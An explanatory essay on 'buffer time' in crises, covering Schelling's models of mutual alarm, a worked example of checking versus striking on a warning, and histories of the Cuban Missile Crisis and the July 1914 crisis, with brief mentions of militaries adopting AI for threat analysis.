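# Buffer Time in International Crises: What It Has Done for Diplomacy and How AI Changes It

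## What is buffer time, and when does it help?

Buffer time is the interval between when a government first notices a rival's move and when it can no longer respond effectively. The move may be an army gathering at a border, a missile launch or a new weapons program, and the interval may last minutes or years. Diplomats and leaders have used it to find out what is happening, choose among responses and talk with the other side. Armed forces are now introducing artificial intelligence (AI) to watch for threats, sort evidence and propose responses during this interval, which may change how long it lasts and what people can do with it.

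The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary *AI Is Raising Nuclear Risks in South Asia* uses a related term, calling for crisis-time "decision buffers", meaning mechanisms that slow down action at critical moments. Such mechanisms are one way to protect buffer time, which is the interval itself, whether or not it is protected.

### The stages

Suppose satellite photographs show a rival's tanks heading for a border that they could cross in ten days, and the defender's reinforcements need four days to get there. The defender has six days of buffer time, which must cover several steps. The time starts at detection, when an analyst sees the columns and recognizes a possible threat. The defender then checks whether the pictures are current and whether the tanks are on a yearly exercise. Next is attribution, or establishing who is behind the move, which is easy with tanks but can be hard with a cut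 cable or a computer intrusion. Officials brief the leaders, who deliberate over what the rival wants and what they could do about it. Meanwhile, the defender may communicate with the rival through ambassadors, a telephone line or a public warning. The last step is execution, when the units receive their orders and start to move.

If checking takes two of the six days, briefing takes one and sending orders takes one, leaders have two days left to think and talk. Those two days are decision time, which can shrink to nothing while buffer time stays the same. Real crises are also less orderly than the list. For example, an answer from the rival may make analysts re-examine their photographs, and a nervous general may move units before anyone has briefed the president.

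A government can lengthen the interval by noticing a threat sooner or by staying able to respond for longer. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) compared the two methods for nuclear forces. He explained that radar and satellites may give a country the few minutes it needs to launch its missiles and planes before an attack destroys them. Submarines, mobile missiles and hardened underground silos depend less on warning, because they can survive the attack and retaliate afterwards. Schelling thought the choice between the two methods mattered greatly for the risk of war by mistake. Forces that can survive an attack spare a government the awful choice it would otherwise face at every ambiguous alarm, when it might have only fifteen minutes to launch its weapons or risk losing them.

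### Crisis time and arms-race time

In a chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), the nuclear policy analyst James Acton sorts governments' reactions to the fear of a nuclear attack by how long each takes. Firing first takes seconds to days. Raising the alert takes hours or days. In August 1978, after two Soviet missile submarines came dangerously close to the East Coast, the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases and then dispersed planes from them. Redeploying existing weapons takes months or years, and building new ones takes years. Acton treats all these reactions as one phenomenon because they share a cause, the fear that the opponent might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

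This account of motives is persuasive, but for diplomacy we need to treat two timescales separately. In crisis time, which runs from minutes to weeks, leaders must work with the weapons, plans and telephone lines they already have. In arms-race time, which runs over years, they can change all of these and negotiate limits. But Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, warned that the analysis behind an arms agreement can go out of date before the parties sign it, and that a satellite expected to give both sides warning one year may look like a targeting aid for an attacker a year later.

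What governments build in the years before a crisis also determines how many minutes they will have to make decisions during it. Schelling wrote that weapons developed since 1945 had "inhumanly compressed the time available to make the most terrible decisions."

### What time buys and what it costs

Extra time helps most when the facts are in doubt. A government that can wait can recheck a radar track, ask a second source, or learn whether an explosion was an accident. It can also hear from more people. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) observed that a quick decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be present and whether a particular study is finished. With a few more days, the absent adviser can return, the study can be completed, and somebody may propose a response that the first meeting overlooked. The best-known case is the deliberations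 during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, notes in an analysis of AI advice that groupthink, the tendency of a close group to agree too soon, often sets in when people are short of time.

Allies and legislatures also need time, and a leader who expects to have none may plan to act without them. President Dwight Eisenhower told a group of congressmen that if they were away and he waited for them before acting, they would start impeaching him. Michael Gerson recounts the remark in Colby and Gerson.

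Buffer time also helps a government deal with its rival. Fink (2019) describes a crisis as an intermediate point between peace and war, in which opponents make threats, shift forces and alter alert levels while their diplomats look for a way out. Routine military preparations may contradict what the diplomats are trying to convey. Working out which message to believe takes time, and bargaining takes more. Schelling examined cases in which each side would rather attack than trust the other, and found that the only efficient way out was a binding agreement. Even where such agreements were possible, Schelling added, something would have to delay the fighting long enough for the two sides to reach one. A delay may also let tempers cool, although a new incident or an angry public can just as easily inflame them.

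Waiting also has risks. The rival may use the days to finish its move, so that the defender has to reverse a seizure instead of preventing it. The Carnegie Endowment analysis describes this as a loss of initiative that leaves a country one step behind its adversary. The defender's forces may also be destroyed while it waits. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, studied the American B-47 bombers that would fly to overseas bases as war approached. He estimated that a Soviet strike with 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 percent of them. Gerson, in Colby and Gerson, traces how this weakness helped to make striking first a central part of American war plans. Eisenhower reasoned that he could recall bombers that were in the air, but that bombers left on the ground might be destroyed before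 they could take off.

A long wait at high alert also makes accidents more likely. Acton points out that dispersing weapons can raise the probability of an unauthorized launch, especially if commanders are authorized in advance to fire. Readiness declines over time, too. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted on the blog Isegoria in 2026, gives the example of bombers that take off on a warning and return needing fuel, with tired crews, less ready for war than before they left. Schelling viewed the railway mobilizations of 1914 the same way. Israel's army relies so heavily on reservists that the country cannot keep them mobilized indefinitely without leaving workplaces short of staff. In each case, preparation creates a second deadline, because leaders come under pressure to use the force before it becomes less ready.

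Standing down is also difficult, because the side that relaxes first is briefly exposed. Schelling therefore wanted governments to think in advance about a "synchronized relaxation", a schedule on which both sides would lower their alert together.

The length of the interval is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps diplomacy. Six days in which a defender's forces stay safe may leave more room for diplomacy than sixty days in which those forces wear out.

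### Mutual alarm

A shortage of time is more dangerous when both sides face it at once. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND paper, Schelling (1958) asked whether the fear of attack can reinforce itself. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and every such thought is a reason to fire first. When striking first gives an advantage, one side's fear of attack gives the other a reason to act sooner.

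Schelling then modeled the intuition as a simple game, and the result was less alarming than the story. Each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at *h*, suffering such an attack at −*h*, and a simultaneous attack at 0. There is also a probability *P*, known to both sides, that the other side will attack when it should not, for example through madness or by accident. The expected payoff is (1 − *P*) − *Ph* for holding back and (1 − *P*)*h* for attacking, so holding back is better as long as *P* is below 1 − *h*.

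With *h* at 0.5, the limit is 0.5. Both players still choose peace if each has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally, but both attack if that chance is 80 percent. Below the limit, each player can see that the other has no sufficient reason to attack, so worrying about the other's worries gives neither a further reason to do so. The limit falls as a surprise attack becomes more rewarding. At *h* = 0.9 it is only 0.1, so a fairly small risk of madness or accident is enough to make two calm players go to war.

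The spiral returns if fear makes the householder more likely to shoot by reflex, because the burglar sees this and becomes more frightened too. Schelling found a similar process in warning systems, driven by calculation rather than reflex. An operator may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for a plane. For a given budget, requiring less evidence before responding makes the system less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to respond to a false alarm. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will reasonably require less evidence. This raises the chance that it will attack by mistake, so its rival has reason to require less evidence too. Depending on the numbers, these adjustments may level off or keep escalating.

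Time lets a government gather better evidence before it acts. Schelling reasoned that if striking an hour sooner brings no advantage and striking an hour later brings no loss, a government can wait to learn whether the war is real. The pressure to hurry comes from the advantage of striking first. Attacking because one believes the other side is about to attack is called pre-emption. (In a preventive war, a state attacks because it fears a worse position years later, without expecting an attack now.) Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first when war looks possible. Schelling wrote that both sides can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait" if both have weapons that can survive an attack.

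According to Fink, American and Soviet experts generally took crisis stability to mean "first strike stability" between their nuclear forces. Acton considers this definition too narrow because emotion, bad advice and poor communication can also push a leader to pre-empt, even though analysts find them harder to count than missiles. A few more hours of decision time could have the most effect on these human factors.

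Pre-emptive wars seem to be rare. An essay from the Carnegie Council cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who counted three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher best estimate, 29 percent of the 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon, but that count includes preventive wars, which the Carnegie Council essay calls common. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains that a first-strike advantage seldom outweighs the losses from war by itself. But it shrinks the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting, so it can still contribute to wars that begin for other reasons.

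The historian Francis Gavin (2026) goes further in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, finding little historical evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or unintended escalation, driven mainly by military considerations, have been the primary causes of modern wars. Pearl Harbor surprised the United States tactically, but it followed American demands on Japan that both governments knew made war very likely. Gavin thinks politics deserves more attention than weapons. Acton had already answered a similar criticism by arguing that Schelling never claimed mutual alarm was the main cause of war, only that it could be the final push when relations were already close to breaking down.

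The two positions are compatible. Gavin's implies that extra days help governments that are looking for a way out, whereas a government set on war will use them to prepare. However, the record consists almost entirely of wars between conventional armies, so it is weak evidence about crises in which leaders might have only minutes to decide.

Gavin also points out that Schelling advised governments to exploit the danger as well as to reduce it. In a 1961 memo to President John F. Kennedy on the Berlin crisis, Schelling treated nuclear weapons as a way to raise the risk to the Soviet Union. Even *Arms and Influence* allows that some instability can make governments careful, as passengers may sit stiller in a canoe than in a rowboat. So leaders do not always want their rival to feel it has plenty of time.

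### Checking or acting: a worked example

A simple calculation shows when a pause does more good than harm. Suppose a government receives a warning of attack that has probability *p* of being real. It can strike at once, or it can check first and strike unless the check shows the alarm is false. *A* is the harm from striking on a false alarm, and *D* is the harm from checking during a real attack, through forces and options lost in the delay. The check identifies a share *c* of false alarms and, by assumption, never mistakes a real attack for a false alarm. Damage that a real attack would do under either choice cancels out.

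Striking at once then has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*A*. Checking first has an expected loss of *pD* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*A*: the price of delay if the attack is real, plus the price of a mistaken strike if the alarm is false and the check misses it. Checking is the better choice when

*pD* < *c*(1 − *p*)*A*.

Schelling makes a similar argument, comparing the odds of being attacked with the harm of mistakenly attacking divided by the harm of mistakenly not attacking.

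If a warning is probably real (*p* = 0.6), the check is good (*c* = 0.9), and *A* = 100, checking first gives the lower expected loss only when *D*, the loss from delay, is below 60. When *D* is 20, the expected loss is 16 for a government that checks first and 40 for one that acts at once. When *D* is 100, the expected loss from checking rises to 64, while the loss from acting at once stays at 40. In both cases, checking cuts the chance of a mistaken attack from 40 percent to 4 percent. Acting at once can therefore be the better choice by a government's own estimates, even though it makes a mistaken attack ten times more likely.

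The limit depends heavily on the inputs. Checking is worthwhile only while *D* is below 10 if the warning is 90 percent likely to be real, but the limit rises to 210 if it is 30 percent likely. In the original case, a check that clears only 30 percent of false alarms lowers the limit from 60 to 20. Reducing the harm from waiting and making the check more reliable are therefore separate ways to make checking worthwhile.

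The example is much simpler than a real crisis. In practice, a check sometimes dismisses a real attack as a false alarm, as when the operator mistakes one for a seagull. The harm from delay changes from minute to minute, and there is no common scale for comparing a war begun by mistake with a war begun late. Leaders usually have options besides striking and waiting, such as dispersing their bombers or telephoning the rival. The check itself may cause alarm if it involves sending aircraft toward the other side's border.

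Most importantly, the example treats *p* as fixed, although the rival is making the same calculation. If the rival faces the same figures and a loss from delay of 40, it checks at *p* = 0.6, because 40 is under the limit of 60. Suppose it then learns that the first government has stopped checking and will strike on any warning, and raises its estimate of *p* to 0.7. The limit drops to about 39. The expected loss is now 31 from checking and 30 from acting at once, so the rival stops checking too, which gives the first government more reason to fear an attack.

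The same link can work in the other direction. A country whose forces can survive an attack has a low *D*, so it can wait and check. A rival that knows this has less reason to expect a hasty strike, so it can lower its own *p* and wait as well. Schelling called this effect "double security", and it depends on the rival knowing that the forces can survive.

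## What did thirteen days make possible in the Cuban Missile Crisis?

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began to install nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach most of the United States. President John F. Kennedy learned of them on October 16, and on October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first favored an air strike, but the crisis ended in a negotiated settlement, so people often cite it to show what leaders can do when they don't have to act at once. It is also unusually easy to study. The journalist Michael Dobbs, in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, considers it the best-documented case of a president making decisions in a grave national emergency.

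### Why there was time

On October 14 an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for medium-range missiles in western Cuba. Intelligence specialists estimated that the missiles would be ready to fire in about ten days. In his 1971 chapter *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, the political scientist Alexander George recounts that one of Kennedy's first decisions was to use all the time available and not let anyone hurry him. Kennedy might have had more time, but in September his administration had stopped flying U-2s over western Cuba because new Soviet anti-aircraft missiles might shoot one down.

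The interval may also have been shorter than anyone in Washington thought. Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, writes that the first missiles were already combat-ready when the U-2 photographed them, and that Soviet crews needed only a few days to arm them with warheads stored nearby. If so, the chance to strike before any missile could be fired was disappearing while the advisers were still comparing options. In practice, decision time depends on when leaders believe their options will run out, so overestimating the time available probably helped diplomacy. Advisers who thought they had only two or three days would have had a strong argument for bombing at once.

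Secrecy protected Kennedy's time to deliberate. Until the evening of October 22, the crisis involved only a handful of men in Washington, according to The New York Review of Books. Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* (1969) records that on October 18 his brother met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, without revealing that he knew about the missiles. Khrushchev could not respond to a discovery he had not heard about, and neither Congress nor the newspapers could demand immediate action. But only Washington gained time from the secrecy. Khrushchev learned of the discovery when Kennedy announced it on television on October 22, which left him less than six of the thirteen days to reconsider.

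### From air strike to blockade

Kennedy worked through the problem with about fifteen advisers, who became known as the Executive Committee, or ExComm. Most of them first thought he would have to bomb the missile sites, and Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, recalled that a "surgical" strike appealed to Kennedy too on the first two days. When the only options briefly seemed to be bombing the missiles or accepting them, Kennedy pressed the group for other ideas. The next day, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara developed the idea of a naval blockade.

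Support for the air strike fell as the advisers examined it. Military planners could not promise to find and destroy every missile, and the Soviets might fire any that were left at American cities. Some advisers had hoped that a private warning would make Khrushchev back down before any bombs fell. A few extra days gave Sorensen time to try writing one, but every version was an ultimatum that no great power could accept, and it might give the Soviets a justification for striking first. Sorensen then turned away from the air strike.

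In a broadcast interview that December, Kennedy said he doubted that "we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did" if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours (American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*, 1962). He recalled that when he showed members of Congress the evidence on October 22, several of them proposed a different course. He thought they would probably have come to agree with him if they had spent five days on the alternatives, as his advisers had.

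Kennedy was explaining a success, and the members of Congress differed from his advisers in more than the time they had to think. Still, he admitted that his own first judgment had been worse, which fits what Sorensen remembered. He also gave a reason not to expect too much from deliberation. His advisers had unanimously supported the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

The week left some large questions open. George points out that the supporters of the blockade had no definite plan for using it to remove missiles already on the island. McNamara argued that the blockade would "maintain the options," meaning that Kennedy could still bomb later. The group never settled whether to go straight to an air strike if the blockade failed or to take a series of smaller steps first.

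The advisers also did not seriously consider leaving the missiles in place. McNamara thought they posed a domestic political problem, not a military one. Paul Nitze, one of his assistant secretaries, disagreed, because missiles so close by would cut the warning time for American bombers in the southeastern states from fifteen minutes to two or three. But Kennedy had little choice anyway. In September he had publicly pledged not to tolerate offensive weapons in Cuba, and five more days of discussion could not undo that pledge. Glaeser quotes a conversation in which the Kennedy brothers agreed that Congress would have impeached the president for doing nothing.

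### How the blockade made more time

A blockade could keep new missiles out of Cuba but could not remove the ones already there. According to George, its advantage was that it let Kennedy begin the confrontation without using force, then divide one dangerous act into smaller ones and decide on each separately.

Kennedy announced the blockade, which he called a "quarantine," on the evening of Monday, October 22. He waited until Tuesday for the Organization of American States to approve it, and set it to begin on Wednesday morning. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1962) carried a letter on Tuesday in which he asked that both leaders avoid making the situation "more difficult to control than it already is." That night the British ambassador suggested moving the blockade line closer to Cuba to give the Soviets more time to think. Kennedy moved it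 from 800 miles to 500, although the navy wanted to keep its ships away from fighter planes based on the island.

Kennedy let a Soviet tanker and an East German passenger ship through, over the objections of some advisers. On Friday the navy boarded its first ship, the *Marucla*, a Lebanese-registered vessel under Soviet charter. Kennedy had picked it because boarding it would show that he meant to enforce the quarantine but would not directly affront the Soviet Union.

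George, working largely from memoirs, believed that Khrushchev pulled back his weapons ships at the last moment on Wednesday, perhaps because the US Navy was harassing their submarine escorts. But later research by Dobbs, in a book that The Moscow Times' *Close Shots* reviews, shows that the American warships were more than 600 kilometers away and that Khrushchev had ordered his ships to turn back the day before. The interval that mattered was therefore the day and a half between Kennedy's speech and the start of the quarantine. If the navy had begun stopping ships without notice, Khrushchev would have had no chance to recall them first. George singles out Kennedy's decision to move the quarantine line on Tuesday night as a case of politics overriding military needs, but Khrushchev had already recalled the missile ships, so the move probably did not keep them and the warships apart.

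U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, helped turn this pause into an agreement. On October 25 he asked Khrushchev to keep his ships out of the area for a limited time and asked Kennedy to avoid confronting them. According to the journalist Elie Abel, whom George cites, an American official had arranged for someone to suggest this appeal to U Thant. Both leaders accepted. Khrushchev could grant a request from the United Nations with less embarrassment than a demand from Kennedy. The Soviet delegate, Zorin (1962), reported in *Telegram from Soviet delegate to the UN Zorin to USSR Foreign Ministry* that U Thant got permission from each side to show its answer to the other.

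Soviet crews used the same days to finish the missile sites. "The greatest single drawback to the blockade was time," Sorensen wrote. By Friday American intelligence had found at least thirty medium-range missiles in Cuba and thought that some might be ready within hours, so the advisers who wanted an air strike began to press for it again. Kennedy's own preparations had given him a second deadline, because the United States was moving troops and planes to the southeast for a bombing campaign that could begin around October 29, with an invasion to follow.

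### Two letters and a private promise

On Friday, October 26, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long personal letter (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962). He compared the crisis to a rope with a "knot of war" that both men were pulling tighter. He wrote that if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba or support an invasion, Soviet military specialists would no longer be needed on the island. American officials took this as an offer to remove the missiles, though Khrushchev did not explicitly make one. The same day, Aleksander Fomin, a Soviet embassy official, discussed a similar exchange over a back channel with the television journalist John Scali. Each man later said the idea came from the other.

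A messenger brought the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 9:43 a.m. Washington time (4:43 p.m. in Moscow). The embassy had to translate it before cabling it home. The State Department passed it to the White House at 9:15 p.m., about eleven and a half hours after the embassy received it, according to the department's heading on the copy in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). Official messages typically took six hours during the crisis, according to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*.

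Kennedy had not yet answered Khrushchev's previous letter when Radio Moscow broadcast another on Saturday morning. Khrushchev now also wanted the United States to remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. The United States and Turkey had agreed in 1959 to deploy fifteen of them there, according to a chronology by Chang and Kornbluh (1998). Some American officials wondered whether Khrushchev was still in charge, and McNamara and others spent part of a meeting trying to work out which of his recent messages had come first.

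If the Friday letter had arrived by noon, Kennedy might have accepted its terms before Khrushchev asked for more. Whether that would have ended the crisis depends on why Khrushchev raised his demands. Some ExComm members suspected that hard-liners in Moscow had overruled him. George suggests that he may have asked for more because Scali had told Fomin that Washington was interested in the first offer. In that case, a faster reply might have brought the higher demand sooner. Kennedy answered at 8:05 p.m. on Saturday, more than 34 hours after the letter reached the embassy (*Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*, 1962). Transmission accounts for only about a third of that delay. For most of it, the letter was already in Washington, where Saturday's broadcast had complicated the answer.

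Kennedy replied publicly to the Friday letter and dealt with Turkey in private. At 7:45 p.m. on Saturday Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, at the Justice Department. Accounts of the meeting, compared by the National Security Archive, a research organization in Washington, disagree. In his memoir Robert Kennedy wrote that he ruled out any exchange involving Turkey, though he expected the missiles there to be gone soon after the crisis. Dobrynin (1962), in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, reported that the president was ready to agree on Turkey too if the agreement stayed secret. In 1989 Sorensen, who had edited the memoir, admitted that he had removed a "very explicit" statement that the Turkish missiles were part of the deal. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1962) reports that Robert Kennedy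 confirmed the understanding to him on October 30, again on condition that nobody connect it with Cuba.

Keeping the promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey secret let the United States seek a quick decision on Cuba and deal with Turkey later. Robert Kennedy wanted an answer about Cuba within a day, but he told Dobrynin that the withdrawal from Turkey would take four or five months because of procedures in NATO, to which both Turkey and the United States belonged. If President Kennedy had made the exchange public, he would have had to defend it to his allies that weekend, while the missiles in Cuba were being made ready.

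In the last two days, both leaders also bypassed the slow official channel. Kennedy released his Saturday letter to the press. Khrushchev announced his acceptance over the radio on Sunday, and Kennedy replied to the broadcast before the official text had reached him (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*). Broadcasts were fast but public, so neither man could use them to discuss Turkey. They discussed it through Dobrynin, who had no hotline to Moscow and had to call a Western Union bicycle messenger to send his cable, according to AwesomeStories' educational web page *The Secret Deal*.

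### Accidents while the leaders waited

Every extra day also kept tired and frightened soldiers on alert. On October 27, while the leaders bargained, three incidents could have started a war that neither wanted.

A Soviet anti-aircraft battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. Glaeser explains that the Soviet commander on the island had forbidden his forces to act without his confirmation, but he had fallen ill and his deputies could not reach him. They had just spent a sleepless night expecting an American invasion, and their training had taught them that bombers usually follow reconnaissance planes. Many of Kennedy's advisers assumed that Moscow had ordered the attack, and some urged him to bomb the battery, but he decided not to.

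Later that day another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace on its way back from the North Pole, where it had been collecting air samples to track Soviet nuclear tests. The air force had scheduled the flight in advance, and nobody had canceled it. Soviet fighters went up to intercept the plane, and American fighters with nuclear air-to-air missiles met it as it left. Khrushchev pointed out to Kennedy the next day that the Soviets could have mistaken the flight for the last reconnaissance before a bombing raid.

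In the early evening, American forces were dropping practice depth charges, much weaker than real ones, to signal the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Washington had explained this signal to Moscow, but the explanation probably never reached the submarine. B-59 had been under water for days, its batteries were nearly empty, and men were fainting from the heat. When it surfaced, crew members recalled, an American plane fired its machine guns. The captain ordered an emergency dive and told the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. The submarine group's chief of staff, who had been assigned to travel on B-59, persuaded him not to use it.

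Glaeser objects to calling these events accidents, because some loss of control is predictable whenever armed forces leave their barracks. Communications become less reliable, and local officers have to use their own judgment more. Kennedy could see this happening on his own side, but he and Khrushchev each assumed that the other remained in control, so each was liable to mistake a local officer's decision for the other leader's.

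The length of the crisis made this worse, because heat and exhaustion built up aboard B-59 over days of pursuit. But attacking in the first week, on what Washington knew then, could easily have been more dangerous than waiting. Glaeser writes that the Soviets had about 40,000 troops in Cuba, where the CIA assumed there were a few thousand at most, and roughly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that Washington knew almost nothing about. An American invasion force would probably have faced those weapons on the beaches.

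### How a deadline helped

Until the U-2 was shot down, Kennedy had avoided giving Khrushchev a deadline. Afterwards he feared that another loss would force him to retaliate and that neither side could then stop the fighting from spreading. So Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the United States needed an answer the next day. He remembered describing this as "a statement of fact." Dobrynin reported it as a request, and George calls it a tacit ultimatum, but all three accounts give the same deadline. Dobrynin, who had never seen Robert Kennedy so upset, wrote that Kennedy kept returning to the shortage of time.

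Khrushchev was frightened too. That December he told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that on the morning of October 27 he had received information that the Americans would attack Cuba within two or three days. He said he had needed to act immediately to prevent it.

With less pressure, Khrushchev might have held out for more. George describes how he could have stopped work on the sites, left the missiles in place, waited for Washington to calm down, and then bargained slowly for larger concessions. Many governments at the United Nations already liked the idea of an open exchange of bases. Such a negotiation might have lasted weeks, with the submarines still at sea and the air-defense crews still waiting for an invasion.

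The deadline may have been less firm than Khrushchev feared. The air force could have been ready to strike in thirty hours, but McNamara later said he would have recommended adding petroleum to the blockade instead. George concludes that Kennedy would probably not have attacked at once. Glaeser thinks that if Khrushchev had refused, Kennedy would more likely than not have invaded, because of pressure from voters and his own advisers. Kennedy had not decided. So the fear of running out of time may have produced a settlement while some time was left.

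### The dispute over the lesson

George concluded from the crisis that leaders should slow down their military moves and leave gaps between them, so that the opponent has time to interpret each one, reconsider and send new orders. But he recognized that a government that wants its rival to undo something usually has to create urgency, and that the rival may use every pause to strengthen its position, as the Soviet crews did. Kennedy slowed events down for most of a week and then sped them up at the end, a change he improvised. George thought the most important lesson was how hard it had been to make threats work without going to war, even for the stronger side.

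For about a quarter of a century, people saw the crisis as Kennedy's finest hour, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. In *The Missile Crisis* (1975), the political scientist James Nathan objected that the crisis had become a misleading "model" of how foreign policy works. He listed seven beliefs that it seemed to confirm, including that leaders can manage and even win a crisis, that domestic politics matters little during one, and that the Soviets seldom negotiated except under duress.

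Nathan was writing fourteen years before Sorensen's admission, and most of what has emerged since supports him. Kennedy gave up the missiles in Turkey, so he did not simply win. Domestic politics ruled out some of his options from the start. The crisis was also not fully managed, because nobody in Washington or Moscow was directing the captain of the submarine B-59. Morgan (2023) writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* that the crisis is now seen as a "dangerous draw" that the two sides reached through miscalculation, last-minute compromise and good luck.

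This evidence counts heavily against the idea that skilled leaders can control a crisis. It counts less against George's advice to slow down, though Glaeser's work suggests that slowing decisions at the top is not enough. Kennedy slowed his own decisions, but much of his military carried on. While he put off the boarding of Soviet ships, the navy was hunting Soviet submarines, the air force was flying its scheduled missions and the army was preparing to invade. To a Soviet officer in a submarine or at a radar screen, this did not look like a pause. Kennedy worried throughout about repeating 1914, a comparison that the political scientist Ole Holsti later made in detail, but his own delay could not by itself prevent a repeat.

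Time mattered most in the first week. Without those days, Kennedy would probably have ordered an air strike. The evidence for this comes from people who favored a strike at first, including Kennedy himself. After October 22, it is harder to separate the effect of having time from the effect of how the leaders used it. Khrushchev turned his ships around within a day, and Kennedy held back when the U-2 was shot down, but two more aggressive leaders could have used the same hours to escalate.

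It is unclear how much the secret concession on Turkey influenced Khrushchev. The concession was real, but George, who knew of it only as a private assurance, argued that Khrushchev would not have removed the missiles for concessions alone. When Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's terms, he also mentioned an earlier order to stop work on the missile sites. If he gave that order before he read Dobrynin's report of the meeting, fear of an attack may have mattered more than the concession. George could not establish which came first.

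Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, thought the president had been "phenomenally lucky." George replied that by Saturday night Kennedy had earned the remaining luck he needed. That is a fair answer about Khrushchev's decision, but George did not know about the nuclear torpedo on B-59, which became public only decades later.

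## Why did a month not prevent war in July 1914?

The crisis that led to the First World War lasted 37 days, almost three times as long as the Cuban missile crisis. It began on June 28, 1914, when Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. By August 4, Germany was at war with Russia, France, Belgium and Britain. But Austria-Hungary and Germany had spent the first 25 days preparing in secret, so the other governments had only the last 12 to deal with the danger.

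### Who had the time

Nationalist groups in Belgrade, the Serbian capital, had radicalized Princip and the other conspirators, according to the scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Leaders in Vienna wanted to settle their conflict with Serbia by force, although Russia was likely to protect it. On July 6 Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary even if Russia intervened.

Rauchensteiner writes in *The First World War* that Vienna agreed on July 7 to send Serbia a list of demands and had it essentially ready by July 12. Vienna then waited eleven days to deliver it because Raymond Poincaré, the president of France, was about to visit his Russian allies in St. Petersburg, and the Austrians did not want French and Russian leaders to be together when Serbia received the demands. They even delayed the delivery by an hour because Poincaré's party was leaving later than expected.

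The secrecy worked. On July 6 a senior British diplomat, Arthur Nicolson, remarked that Britain had no very urgent question in the rest of Europe (Van Evera 1984, *The Cult of the Offensive*). Serbia received the demands at 6 p.m. on July 23 and had 48 hours to answer. Its prime minister was away on an election campaign, so the finance minister had to receive the document (Mental Floss, *WWI Centennial*). Berlin already expected that Serbia could hardly agree (Rauchensteiner). Serbia accepted most of the demands, but Austria-Hungary broke off relations anyway and declared war on July 28. A German diplomat explained that the declaration was meant to forestall mediation.

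| Government | What it had to respond to | Time it had |
|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary | The assassination | 25 days before it delivered its demands |
| Germany | Austria-Hungary's request for support on July 5 | 18 days before the demands went out |
| Serbia | The demands | 48 hours |
| Russia | The demands | About 4 days before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia |
| Britain | The demands | About 6 days before Russia ordered general mobilization |
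| France | The demands | About 2 days between Poincaré's return by sea and Germany's ultimatums |
| Russia | Germany's ultimatum of July 31 to stop mobilizing | 12 hours |

The Germans hoped that Austria-Hungary could defeat Serbia before anyone else reacted. Kurt Riezler, an aide to the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, summed up the plan as "fait accompli and then friendly." Van Evera points out that the plan's secrecy also kept the Germans from learning what they were risking, because Britain and Russia could not warn them about the consequences of a move they did not know was coming. Van Evera believes that German leaders narrowly preferred peace to a world war. If so, an earlier warning might have made them draw back.

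### The last week's diplomacy

Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, proposed on July 26 that Britain, France, Germany and Italy hold a conference in London. Germany refused, saying that it could not bring its ally Austria-Hungary before a court of other powers. It still hoped to confine the war to Serbia and believed that Russia was bluffing.

Kaiser Wilhelm II, the German emperor, read Serbia's reply on July 28 and wrote that "every reason for war drops away" (quoted in Holsti, 1965, *The 1914 Case*). He suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, just across the river from its territory, and hold it as security during negotiations. Grey took up much the same idea, which became known as the "Halt in Belgrade." But Bethmann passed on the Kaiser's version only after Austria-Hungary had declared war, and omitted his view that there was no longer a reason for war. Rauchensteiner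 also asks who could have guaranteed that the rest of Europe would stand by while Austrian troops held the city.

The Austrian chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, did not expect to invade Serbia until about August 12, so there was still time for talks on that front. The deadline that ended the talks came from the larger armies of Russia and Germany.

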